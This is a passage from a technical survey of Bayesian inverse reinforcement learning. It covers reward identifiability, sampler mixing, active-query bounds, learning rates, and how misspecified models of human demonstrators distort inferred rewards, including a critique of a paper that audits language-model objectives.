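If the two experts share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, the condition reduces to the one for a single expert with state-only rewards. The chessboard walker who must always move again fails this condition. Rolland and colleagues also show that no number of experts can fully determine the reward when the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather, because a bonus for sunshine wouldn't change any expert's choices.

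The reward can be hard to learn even when the rank condition holds exactly. Cao and colleagues note that the equations must also be well conditioned, because observed frequencies contain errors. Suppose that in the second building each door leads to the wrong room only 1% of the time. Comparing the two experts still identifies the difference in value between the rooms in principle, but the signal is 100 times weaker than with a full swap, so the learner needs roughly 10,000 times as many demonstrations for the same precision.

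A known deadline can provide the information that would otherwise come from extra experts. On the last step, the expert's choices depend only on immediate reward, so they reveal differences in it. Choices at earlier steps also reflect the reward the expert can still collect. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in deterministic environments, this can determine a reward that does not change over time. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions. Every state must be reachable at one common time, which again rules out the chessboard walker. In their example with three states and cycles of two and three steps, observing seven steps is enough. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's policy stays fixed over time, so their model cannot use this information.

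Comparisons between trajectories can reveal more about the reward than actions do. Skalse and colleagues prove that a person's unlimited Boltzmann-distributed comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition if they cover all possible trajectory fragments, including the empty one. This is partly because the rate of mistakes shows how much better one fragment is than another, whereas error-free comparisons would reveal only their order. Similarly, an expert who never errs reveals which actions are best but not by how much.

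### Kernel density Bayesian IRL

*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves a consistency theorem for a Bayesian IRL algorithm and describes it as the first of its kind. The algorithm, kernel density Bayesian IRL, is for a learner who already has demonstrations from other tasks with known rewards. For example, a hospital might know the treatment goals of several doctors and want to infer those of a new one.

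The method replaces the Boltzmann likelihood with an estimate from these training tasks. To score an observed state-action pair under a candidate reward, it counts similar pairs in the training data, giving more weight to tasks whose rewards are close to the candidate. It never has to compute Q∗. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The training set grows without limit, and its rewards cover the space of possible rewards.
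- The width of the kernels, which sets what counts as similar, shrinks as the training set grows, but slowly enough that each estimate still uses many examples.
- The true likelihood and the prior are twice differentiable.
- The possible rewards form a closed and bounded set, and the prior meets Schwartz's first condition.

The posterior then concentrates on rewards that predict the same distribution of state-action pairs as the true reward. These rewards form an equivalence class, like the flat set above. Mandyam and colleagues state that the theorem gives no rate of concentration. The smoothness assumption excludes the standard Boltzmann likelihood, which has kinks where two actions tie for best in a later state.

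The proof also lets the training set grow first, so that the estimated likelihood becomes the true one, and then applies Schwartz's theorem. If both data sets grow together, small errors can accumulate. An error of 1% in each factor of the likelihood compounds to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 demonstrations. A theorem for that case would need a condition on how much faster the training set must grow.

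The experiments use far fewer training rewards than the theorem requires. On a grid of four cells, the true reward is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the training rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). With Gaussian kernels and just these two training tasks, the published formula depends on a candidate reward only through the difference between its first two entries. The rewards of the last two cells would therefore keep their prior distribution. But the reported posterior concentrates around the true reward in those cells, so the runs presumably used training data beyond those described.

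In a simulated sepsis treatment task with a three-feature reward and fewer than 1,000 demonstrations, rewards sampled by the method led to losses lower than or similar to AVRIL's. This suggests that the method learns faster when related tasks are available, but the theorem does not explain why.

### Why more data can slow the sampler

As the number of demonstrations m grows, the posterior's width in the directions that the data determine shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. A random-walk sampler must take steps no larger than this width, or it will reject nearly all of them. Along the flat set, the posterior stays as wide as the prior allows. Crossing a distance ℓ along this set with random steps of size w takes about (ℓ/w)² steps, so the number of steps grows in proportion to m.

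The table shows the effect in the one-state example, with standard normal priors, R₁ as the true reward and a normal approximation to the likelihood. At each update, the sampler picks one of the two rewards at random and redraws it given the other. The last column gives the number of updates needed to shrink the slowest-decaying deviation from the posterior by a factor of e.

| Demonstrations | Standard deviation of the difference | Standard deviation of the average | Updates |
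|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 0.71 | 395 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.71 | 3,930 |

Additional demonstrations constrain the difference between the two rewards more and more tightly but give no information about their average. Changing one reward alone changes both the difference and the average, so the sampler can adjust the average only in tiny steps.

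In many statistical problems, more data make sampling easier. Belloni and Chernozhukov (2007), in *On the Computational Complexity of MCMC-based Estimators in Large Samples*, study posteriors that approach a normal distribution as data grow. The log-density may have small jumps and dips, but their effect must vanish in the region that holds nearly all the probability. For d parameters, a Metropolis walk with Gaussian proposals then needs on the order of d² steps, if it starts from a distribution not too far from the posterior.

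The theorem uses units of 1/√m for each parameter and assumes that the posterior has a bounded width in every direction in these units. This means that the eigenvalues of J, the inverse covariance matrix of the limiting normal distribution, must stay above some positive number. If the data do not determine a direction, the posterior keeps its original width there, which is proportional to √m in these units, so the smallest eigenvalue shrinks like 1/m. Since the bound divides by that eigenvalue, it grows at least in proportion to m, as in the table. The normal approximation also fails in that direction because the posterior keeps the shape of the prior.

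Polynomial-time sampling is still possible, by a different argument, when the learner sees every state often enough. Suppose each state has a unique best action. By consistency, the posterior probability of the set of rewards for which the true optimal policy is optimal tends to 1. If the prior is log-concave, the posterior restricted to this set is log-concave too. The learner can identify this set from the most frequent action in each state.

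Ramachandran and Amir's theorem does not cover this case, because κ grows with m. But Kook and Vempala's algorithm, restricted to the piece, needs on the order of n³ evaluations of the posterior. For 256 rewards, that is about 17 million evaluations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number of demonstrations affects only the logarithmic factors. This result does not extend to the corridor posterior, whose hidden choices leave the best policy undetermined however many demonstrations the learner has.

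### Parameter expansion

*Bayesian learning of noisy Markov decision processes* (Singh, Chopin and Whiteley, 2012) addresses the problem of undetermined directions in a related model, with a remedy that takes little computation. In this model, the expert adds Gaussian noise to the expected next-state value of each action and picks the action with the largest total. Like ValueWalk a decade later, the paper's sampler avoids planning, in this case by drawing the value function V directly.

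Adding a constant to every entry of V, or multiplying V and the noise by the same positive number, does not change the likelihood. Singh and colleagues remove both ambiguities by making V sum to zero and fixing the noise variance at 1. These constraints make the answer unique but do not by themselves make the sampler fast.

The standard sampler for such models is data augmentation. It treats the noisy totals behind each choice as hidden variables and alternates between two draws:

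1. Given V, draw noisy totals for every action in every demonstration, such that the observed action has the largest.
2. Given the totals, draw a new V.

The totals cluster around the current V, and the new V then stays close to the totals, so the chain moves slowly. Between the two draws, parameter expansion shifts and rescales all the totals together by random amounts. The sampler draws these amounts from a distribution chosen to leave the posterior unchanged. This move adds little computation because it involves only two additional numbers, and it lets the chain make in one step a change that would otherwise take many.

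Singh and colleagues tested the method with seven states, three actions and 50 demonstrations. They ran the expanded sampler for 1.5 million steps and discarded half. Versions with only the shift, only the rescaling, or both all gave a posterior mean of about −8.4 for the seventh state. Plain data augmentation gave −3.56 and was still drifting, although it had started closer to the right values. The shift helped more than the rescaling.

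The theory behind the improvement is weaker than a mixing bound. Earlier results show that averages from the expanded sampler have no more variance than averages from the plain one, provided the expanded sampler draws the noisy totals exactly. Singh and colleagues draw them with a Metropolis step, so they rely on experiments to support their version.

The same idea suggests an extra move for PolicyWalk when rewards depend on the action and can vary continuously. The move picks a state, draws c from a distribution symmetric about zero, and adds U(s) − γE[U(s′)] to every reward, where U is c in the chosen state and zero elsewhere. This stays within the flat set, so the likelihood and the optimal policy don't change, and the sampler can accept or reject the move from the prior alone, without new planning. In the one-state example, the move shifts both rewards together, and the number of updates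 would no longer grow with m. The move would not help a chain cross between the two corridors, because their peaks have different optimal policies and the move never changes the policy.

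## How many demonstrations are enough

Learning a good policy can take far fewer demonstrations than learning the reward. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert with α = 4 chooses between two actions whose values differ by 1. It picks the better one 98% of the time, so a single observation favours the right order over the reverse by 55 to 1. Estimating the size of the difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 350 observations, because the estimate depends on how often the expert makes mistakes, which are rare. If the difference is 2, mistakes are even rarer and it takes about 19,000.

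### When to stop asking the expert

In active IRL, the learner chooses the states in which the expert demonstrates. Under the safety criterion of Bajgar and colleagues (2025), it can stop once some policy has regret (lost expected return) below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Choosing states based on earlier demonstrations does not bias the posterior, because the choice depends only on data that the posterior already includes.

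Choosing the question whose answer would reveal most about the apprentice's regret can fail. Suppose the apprentice can take a safe action worth 0 or one of two others, worth 50 and −100, without knowing which is which. It takes the safe action, so its regret is certainly 50. No answer could reveal more about that regret, yet an answer would show which action is worth 50.

Bajgar and colleagues therefore compare the apprentice's action with each alternative separately. They label the action "correct" if the alternative is no better, "approximately correct" if the alternative is better by less than (1−γ)ε, and "not correct" otherwise. Their method, PAC-EIG, queries the state with the largest expected information gain about these labels, which is the expected fall in their entropy. During learning, the apprentice takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state.

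With N states and k actions, the proof has three steps:

1. **An unmet criterion implies an informative state.** Regret is at most the largest loss from a single choice, divided by 1−γ. If every policy has regret of at least ε with probability above δ, then in some state the apprentice's action loses at least (1−γ)ε with probability at least δ/N.
2. **A query there yields a minimum amount of information.** The apprentice's action has a chance of at least 1/k of being optimal in that state, and some particular alternative has a chance of at least δ/(N(k−1)) of being clearly better. The expert would act differently in these two cases. The expected information gain is therefore at least δ(1 − e^(−α(1−γ)ε))² / (4k²(k−1)³N).
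3. **The initial uncertainty is finite.** There are Nk(k−1) labels across all possible apprentice actions, each with three values, so their entropy is at most Nk(k−1) log 3.

Dividing the initial uncertainty by the minimum gain bounds the expected number of queries:

4 log(3) k³(k−1)⁴N² / (δ(1 − e^(−α(1−γ)ε))²).

This holds for any prior, but the expectation averages over rewards drawn from that prior, so the result guarantees little for a true reward that is very improbable under the prior. The unlearnable dimensions of the reward do not matter here, because the labels only compare actions within a state.

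### A trillion queries in theory, fifty in practice

For 100 states, four actions, α = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 1.5 × 10¹² queries. It is the product of four factors, each of which allows for a different worst case:

| Factor | Value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nk(k−1) log 3 | 1,318 | All labels are independent and equally uncertain |
| N/δ | 1,000 | The chance of a serious mistake is spread over all states |
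| 4k²(k−1)³ | 1,728 | It is also spread over the alternatives, and the expert often picks other actions |
| 1/(1 − e^(−0.04))² | 650 | The better action is better by only 0.01 |

Most of the formula's slack comes from the minimum gain per query. An action that is worse by 0.01 produces a regret of 0.1 only if the apprentice makes such a mistake at every step, and most real differences are much larger than 0.01. Even for a perfectly rational expert, the formula gives 2.3 × 10⁹ queries, although seeing the expert act once in each of the 100 states would reveal the optimal policy. The initial uncertainty adds little slack. The labels in a state must fit some ordering of its four actions, which leaves 336 possible combinations per state and lowers the first factor only to 582.

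Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, and they suggest replacing N with the number of states reachable in about 1/(1−γ) steps. The theorem is more useful for showing that learning cannot stall before the criterion is met. Kweon, Hwang and Park's 2023 method can stall because it queries wherever the expert's next action is hardest to predict. In a gridworld with a jail cell where every action has the same effect, it queries the jail forever and learns nothing.

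The experiments included a 10 × 10 gridworld with the same α, γ, ε and δ but five actions, which gives a bound of 9 × 10¹². Each run had two possible starting states. Across 16 random worlds, the best method reached zero true regret and met the criterion by query 50, having asked about at most half of the states.

That method was a variant of PAC-EIG that weights each state's loss by how often the apprentice visits it, but the theorem covers the unweighted version. The unweighted version did about as well as choosing queries to learn the reward, and both did worse than the weighted one. With only two starting states, much of the grid hardly matters to the apprentice. On an 8 × 8 grid where episodes could start anywhere, queries chosen to learn the reward were similar to those chosen to learn the policy.

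The theorem also assumes an exact posterior, while the experiments estimated it from samples. On the larger grid, the learner kept about 500 samples per query. If the probability of a serious mistake in a state is δ/N, or 0.1%, an average of only half a sample would show one. The current apprentice also has 400 labels, so early on nearly every sample probably has a different combination of them. The published estimate of information about the labels then becomes an estimate of information about the reward, which may explain why unweighted PAC-EIG did no better than reward learning.

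A chain that has not mixed could cause a worse failure. In the corridor example, the most useful query is at the junction, where one answer nearly removes the wrong peak. But if every sample comes from the peak where only corridor 1 is worthwhile, the expert's turn looks certain and the query looks uninformative. The learner could then conclude that the criterion is met without ever making that query. Bajgar and colleagues also tried AVRIL in place of a sampler and found its uncertainty estimates unreliable for active learning.

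### Rates for learning a reward

Since some dimensions of the reward are unlearnable, a guarantee about reward learning has to specify what is being estimated. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n for linear rewards and n trajectories. Their rate holds even when the data cannot identify every weight, because they multiply the squared error in each direction by the curvature of their loss function in that direction. The loss has no curvature in directions that the data cannot determine, so errors in those directions do not count.

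The excess Kullback–Leibler divergence falls at the same rate. This is the divergence between the expert's trajectories and those of the recovered policy, minus the divergence for the best policy in the model. Earlier guarantees for IRL gave a rate of 1/√n for the excess loss, so a tenfold improvement required 100 times as many trajectories, rather than 10 times as many. A matching lower bound shows that when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on the rate for the parameters by more than logarithmic factors.

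Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate one of the rewards compatible with a maximum-entropy expert's policy. They first fit the policy by penalised maximum likelihood. Among the rewards that would produce the fitted policy, they then select the one with the smallest mean square over the state-action pairs the expert visits. In Bayesian terms, this reward is the mean of the limiting posterior under a particular Gaussian prior, centred on zero and tighter for pairs the expert visits more often.

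This representative may be far from the true reward. In the one-state example, if R₁ is the true reward, left and right have rewards of 1 and 0, but the rewards inferred from unlimited data would be 0.27 and −0.73.

For states described by d continuous variables and action values with about h bounded derivatives, the squared error falls as

(τ/n)^(2h/(2h+d)),

up to logarithmic factors, where n is now the number of observed state-action pairs. Here τ is the mixing time of the expert's own path through the states, not of a sampler. A slowly mixing path provides fewer effectively independent observations. With the four variables of the pole-balancing problem and h = 2, halving the typical error takes 16 times as much data. With 20 variables it takes about 4,000 times as much, while for a fixed list of weights it takes only four times as much.

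Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same exponent and conclude that the rate is optimal. In the December 2025 version, the lower bound applies to the error at a single state-action pair with independent observations, whereas the upper bound applies to the average error along a Markov chain. A later version proves a lower bound for the average error under Markov sampling. Both lower bounds hold fixed the part of the reward that behaviour does not determine, so they show how hard it is to learn the rest.

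### Estimating the whole set of feasible rewards

A learner can instead estimate every reward compatible with the behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues cite Metelli and colleagues and Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, who do this for perfectly rational experts when the transition probabilities are also unknown. If the transitions were known, seeing each state once would be enough to determine the set of compatible rewards. Much of the data is therefore used to learn the transitions, and the sample counts are not comparable with the number of queries to a fallible expert.

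A guarantee for the whole set of rewards needs no prior, and a user can check whether a policy is acceptable under every reward in the set. But the set is unranked and always includes the uninformative constant rewards. A posterior ranks the rewards in the set, but only through the prior.

For a Boltzmann-rational expert, estimating the feasible set means estimating the differences between action values, which can take thousands of observations where the expert rarely errs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared level of suboptimality. It compares its feasible-set approach with a maximum-entropy baseline that can convert each declared level into a fixed rationality coefficient.

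### Choosing the environment as well

However many demonstrations the learner sees in one environment, they may not determine what to do in another, as in the example of the two doors. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration from a fixed set. They assume that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model and has the same linear reward in every environment. Their method uses a confidence set instead of a posterior. This set is an ellipsoid that contains the true reward weights with high probability, whatever those weights are.

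The learner first cycles through the environments until its estimate is reliable. It then picks the environment where demonstrations would be most informative about the directions it knows least about. The information comes from curvature, so demonstrations in an environment are more informative about a direction when a small change in the weights along it would noticeably change the expert's behaviour there. An apprentice in the same environment would also lose more from an error in that direction. The guarantee on the apprentice's performance is therefore weakest in the environment where the learner has most left to learn.

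After this warm-up, the worst loss across the set falls roughly as 1/n. The rate depends on the number of learnable reward dimensions but not on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, the apprentice may have a further loss from reward directions that no environment in the set reveals, and more demonstrations cannot remove this loss.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes. Without the warm-up, active selection needed 20 trajectories to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. It often chose mazes with unreachable goals, where an expert's random wandering shows that the ordinary squares all have the same reward. When all the environments provided the same information, choosing among them brought no benefit.

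The version without a warm-up also transferred best to new environments in a test with very uneven training sets, but the theorem does not cover that version. The warm-up the theorem requires is impractically long. For a ten-step task with ten learnable dimensions, where the features and α have size 1 and δ = 0.1, the warm-up condition requires more than five million demonstrations. In the experiments, the warm-up was a third of the budget.

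### Auditing a language model

In *The Alignment Auditor* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Bou, Patel and colleagues use Bayesian IRL to infer the objectives of language models. They fine-tuned small and mid-sized models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the fine-tuned model with one from the original model. They then inferred the weights of a reward that is linear in frozen features of the text.

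Each completion counts as a single action, so the inference needs no planning. The likelihood is the comparison model from preference learning, with the fine-tuned model's completion treated as the preferred one. This choice is reasonable because fine-tuning maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. At the exact optimum, the odds that a given completion in the pair came from the fine-tuned model depend only on the difference in reward, as they do in the likelihood.

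Bou and colleagues approximated the posterior with independent Gaussians. They split the data into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the prior for the next. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the log determinant of the posterior covariance fell in every round and ended at −897, compared with −196 for a single round of inference. They present this narrowing of the posterior as evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous, and treat any widening as a sign of conflicting data.

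A short calculation shows that narrowing cannot be evidence of this kind. At the best fit, the variance σⱼ² of weight j satisfies

1/σⱼ² = 1/σ₀ⱼ² + α² Σ E[pᵢ(1−pᵢ)] Δᵢⱼ², summing over pairs i,

where σ₀ⱼ² is the variance before the round, Δᵢⱼ is the difference in feature j, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the observed preference. No term is negative, whichever completion carries the label "preferred". The posterior therefore narrows in every round, even if the labels contradict those of the previous round. Random labels would keep pᵢ near 0.5, where pᵢ(1−pᵢ) is 0.25, whereas a confident prediction of 0.95 gives 0.048. Coin flips would thus narrow the posterior about five times as fast as informative labels.

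The size of the narrowing is also hard to interpret. If the features are the model's full hidden state, there are 2,048 weights, and −897 is only −0.44 per weight. With a prior standard deviation of 1, a typical weight would still have a standard deviation of about 0.8. The model with eight billion parameters reached −1,285, which Bou and colleagues interpret as a more identifiable reward, but spread over 4,096 weights this is −0.31 each. For the same data, exact updating would give the same posterior in five rounds as in one, so the gap between −196 and −897 must come from different amounts of data or from the approximation. Accuracy on pairs was almost the same, at 76% for one round and 75% for five.

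Bou and colleagues ran several other tests:

- **Calibration.** They report that predicted probabilities closely match observed frequencies, with a mean squared error of 0.053 on pairs. But a wrong prediction contributes at least 0.25 to that average, so 25% wrong predictions would give at least 0.062. The accuracy and the error cannot both describe the same predictions.
- **Unusual inputs.** The variance of the inferred reward had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. With standardised features and similar variances for all weights, this follows almost automatically, and the prior alone would produce much the same pattern. The variance did detect prompts with irrelevant keywords inserted far better than the toxicity classifier did.
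- **Retraining.** They fine-tuned the original model again, using the posterior mean as the reward. After round one, this produced broken fragments of text that avoided toxic words. From round two onwards, the text was fluent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

The retraining test is the strongest evidence that the method recovered a useful objective, because it compares the result with a known reward. But the test uses only the posterior mean, so it does not check whether the stated uncertainty is right. An auditor of a deployed model would also have no true reward to compare against.

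## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Nearly all the guarantees about learning from demonstrations assume that the expert chooses actions by the rule in the learner's model. Real people can deviate from that rule because they misjudge how the world works and put off things they mean to do. When the rule is wrong, the posterior still narrows as demonstrations accumulate, but it can narrow around a reward far from the true one. A perfectly mixed Markov chain still reproduces that posterior, including its error.

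### The closest reward under a false model

Suppose the expert takes action a in state s with probability p(a|s), and a fraction w(s) of the demonstrations come from state s. For any reward R, define

K(R) = Σ w(s) Σ p(a|s) log [p(a|s) / P(a|s,R)], summing over states s and actions a.

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's behaviour and the model's predictions. With m demonstrations, the likelihood of a reward with a smaller K exceeds that of a reward with a larger K by a factor of about e raised to m times the difference in K. The posterior therefore concentrates on the rewards with the smallest K, which is zero only if the model can reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly.

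Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove a general version of this result for random samples. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show with examples that a prior that puts weight near the closest model is not enough to guarantee it. They offer only a preliminary extension to data from different distributions, such as an expert's choices in different states. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, prove a similar theorem for Markov chain data in a different learning problem. In a finite decision process with bounded rewards, a Boltzmann model and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the law of large numbers is enough to prove the result if the visit frequencies converge.

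Suppose an expert values an apple at 2, bread at 1 and getting nothing at 0. The expert faces three kinds of choice equally often and usually picks the better option, but takes more care over some choices than others. The learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with α = 1 and fits one value for each food.

| Choice | Expert picks the first | Closest model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or nothing | 55% | 73% |
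| Bread or nothing | 95% | 77% |
| Apple or bread | 62% | 44% |

The closest model assigns a value of 0.99 to the apple and 1.22 to the bread. The learner therefore concludes that the expert prefers bread, even though the expert usually took the apple when choosing between the two. If that choice came up ten times as often as each of the others, the fitted values would be 1.31 for the apple and 0.92 for the bread, which is the right order. When the model is false, the mix of choices can change what the learner concludes, whereas under a correct model it affects only how fast the learner learns.

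The closest reward need not be unique. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the posterior can end up confined to a set of several points without converging. In the one-state example, the candidates R₁ and R₂ predict that the expert goes left 73% and 38% of the time, respectively. An expert that goes left 55.9% of the time is equally far from both, so the logarithm of the posterior odds follows a random walk with no drift. After 10,000 demonstrations, one candidate has a posterior probability above 99% in about 95% of data sets, and that candidate is R₁ about as often as R₂.

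Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) prove in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that when the model is false, Bayesian intervals also stop being valid confidence intervals, even for the closest parameter. Suppose that an expert's long-run frequencies match the Boltzmann rule exactly, but habit gives successive choices a correlation of 0.8. The posterior still centres on the right reward, but its standard deviation is a third of what it should be because the model assumes that choices are independent. In large samples, the 90% intervals contain the true reward only 42% of the time.

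### An impatient expert

Comparing predicted and observed frequencies would expose the error in the food example. Some false models pass this check perfectly.

Suppose an expert with α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5 chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 4 after three steps. The delayed reward is worth 0.5³ × 4 = 0.5 to this expert, so it takes the immediate reward 62% of the time. The learner knows α and the immediate reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. Its estimate x of the delayed reward matches the observed frequency when 0.9³x = 0.5, which gives x = 0.69.

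With that value, the model predicts the expert's choices exactly, so no test of fit on this choice can reveal the error. More data only make the learner more confident. With a broad prior and a normal approximation, the typical 90% intervals for the delayed reward are:

| Demonstrations | 90% interval | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 to 1.15 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 4 |

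Calibration tests on simulated experts would miss the problem too, because the simulated experts would also use a discount factor of 0.9.

The error becomes visible when the delay changes. If the expert has to wait only one step, the delayed reward is worth 2 to it, and it waits 73% of the time, but the learner predicts 41%. The error also matters to an apprentice that plans with a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting for a reward of 4 would be worth 2.9 to this apprentice, but it estimates the reward at 0.69 and takes the reward of 1 instead.

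This assumes that the expert values the delayed reward at 4 but is too impatient to wait for it. The expert might instead be patient and care little about the delayed reward.

### Preferences and irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone can never settle this kind of dispute. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's complete policy and wants to split it into a planner and a reward function.

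Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits the person's behaviour, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more environments helped with the two doors, but it doesn't help here because the planner can account for the new behaviour as well. An apprentice that knows nothing about the reward also can't choose a policy that rules out large regret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that for every policy, there is a reward function under which it has at least half of the largest possible regret.

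The usual response to results like these is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then construct explanations that nobody would accept:

- The person has a reward of zero everywhere, and a planner that always produces the observed policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else, and greedily takes the largest immediate reward.
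- The person gets −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

All of these explanations are short if the sensible one is short. A program for the first can run the sensible planner on the sensible reward, output the resulting behaviour and ignore any other reward it receives, which adds only a few instructions. It also takes very few extra instructions to negate the sensible reward and make the planner do the opposite of what it otherwise would. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore barely helps to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

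How serious this problem is depends on how long "a few instructions" is. A simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit of program, so if a degenerate explanation were 20 bits longer than the sensible one, the sensible one would be a million times as probable. Armstrong and Mindermann bound the extra length by a constant that depends on the programming language, and they assume a "reasonable" language in which it is small. To conclude that the prior favours degenerate explanations, they also need the claim that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest one.

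They state this claim as an informal conjecture. They point out that a full account of human bias must include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from mistakes. These are good reasons to expect a long program, but much of the detail about bias is already in the policy that every explanation must reproduce. Only information beyond the policy supports the conjecture, and the disagreement about rationality is better evidence of such information than the detail about bias.

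Bayesian IRL avoids the theorem by fixing the planner in advance, but the problem returns when the learner also has to infer the planner. For a single-step choice, a reward R with coefficient α predicts the same behaviour as −R with −α. A learner whose priors were symmetric about zero for both would give R and −R equal weight no matter how much behaviour it observed. Requiring α to be positive rules out the reversed explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, because observations alone cannot justify it.

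Few people would object to assuming that experts choose better actions more often than worse ones, but it is harder to agree on whether impatience is a mistake. The expert's answers to questions are behaviour too, so asking helps only if the learner also assumes something about how those answers relate to the expert's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about when others are being irrational, so they must share normative assumptions, and a learner might need only a few of them.

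### Which errors are tolerable

A less ambitious question is how far the expert can depart from a fixed model before the learner infers a misleading reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) answer this for unlimited data in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They determine which demonstrators a model can be used for if the inferred reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one, or must rank all policies in the same order.

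| Learner's model | Tolerated, for the same optimal policies | Tolerated, for the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | No error | Impossible even without error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any expert that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong α |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong α |

The Boltzmann-rational model is thus fairly robust if the aim is only to find optimal policies. It still fails for the impatient expert, because waiting is best at a discount factor of 0.9 and the expert usually doesn't wait.

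The theorem also requires that the model can reproduce the observed behaviour exactly. In the food example, the expert takes the best option most often, as the theorem requires, but two food values cannot reproduce three unrelated frequencies. A separate reward for every action in every situation would fit the frequencies and give the right optimal choices. But the learner could then infer nothing about apples in a new situation, and making that inference possible is the reason for sharing values across situations.

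A wrong α is harmless only in the environment the data come from. Suppose the learner knows that the impatient expert's discount factor is 0.5 but assumes α = 2 instead of 1. It then infers a delayed reward of 6 instead of 4. In the original environment, the learner still correctly prefers the immediate reward of 1. But with a delay of two steps, the expert is indifferent between the two options, while the learner values waiting at 1.5.

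No standard model of the demonstrator tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even if the inferred reward only has to produce the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in either can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing the parts that do not affect the ranking of policies and scaling what remains to length 1. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and about 0.5 means that the rewards are unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, except in environments where actions do not affect the next state.

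Their explanation uses three states. The expert can go from s0 to s2 directly or through s1. For any reward function, suppose 0.9x is added to the reward for the step from s0 to s1, and x is subtracted from the reward for the step from s1 to s2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel, so the expert's choices stay the same. With a discount factor of 0.89, they add 0.01x to the value of the route through s1. If x is 1,000, that route gains 10, which may well change which route is best.

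A Bayesian learner's prior can make this problem less serious. Demonstrations never determine x, so only the prior limits it. If the prior makes values of x far above 1 very unlikely, the route's value will typically change by about 0.01. The theorem covers the worst case over all rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards might avoid that case, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

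For transition probabilities, they give an example on a grid where every move can slip diagonally. Two rewards depend on where the expert lands. The first gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal. The second gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing diagonally to the right. If the action "right" leads to each of the three squares equally often, both rewards average 1. If both also give the opposite values for leftward moves, their averages match for every action. If moves never slip, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

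A further theorem shows that, for any model in which action probabilities vary continuously with the reward, arbitrarily small changes in the expert's policy can reverse the inferred ranking. This typically happens when the expert is almost indifferent. If two actions differ in value by 0.01 and α = 1, the expert picks the better one 50.25% of the time, and a shift of half a percentage point reverses the apparent preference. The distance between the two rewards is then 1, the maximum, although choosing the wrong action loses only 0.01 in value. The theorem matters more when the expert looks indifferent because it is careless, since a tiny difference in its behaviour could then reflect a large difference in value.

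### Small errors in human models

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for a learner that fits one reward by maximum likelihood.

Hong and colleagues first show that if actions are continuous, then for any data set there is a demonstrator that behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, yet leads the learner to a squared error of more than half the largest possible. This demonstrator favours the actions that appear in the data, within windows so narrow that its overall behaviour hardly changes. They consider this unlikely in practice, since a real person's biases do not depend on which actions an observer records.

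Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × K(true reward),

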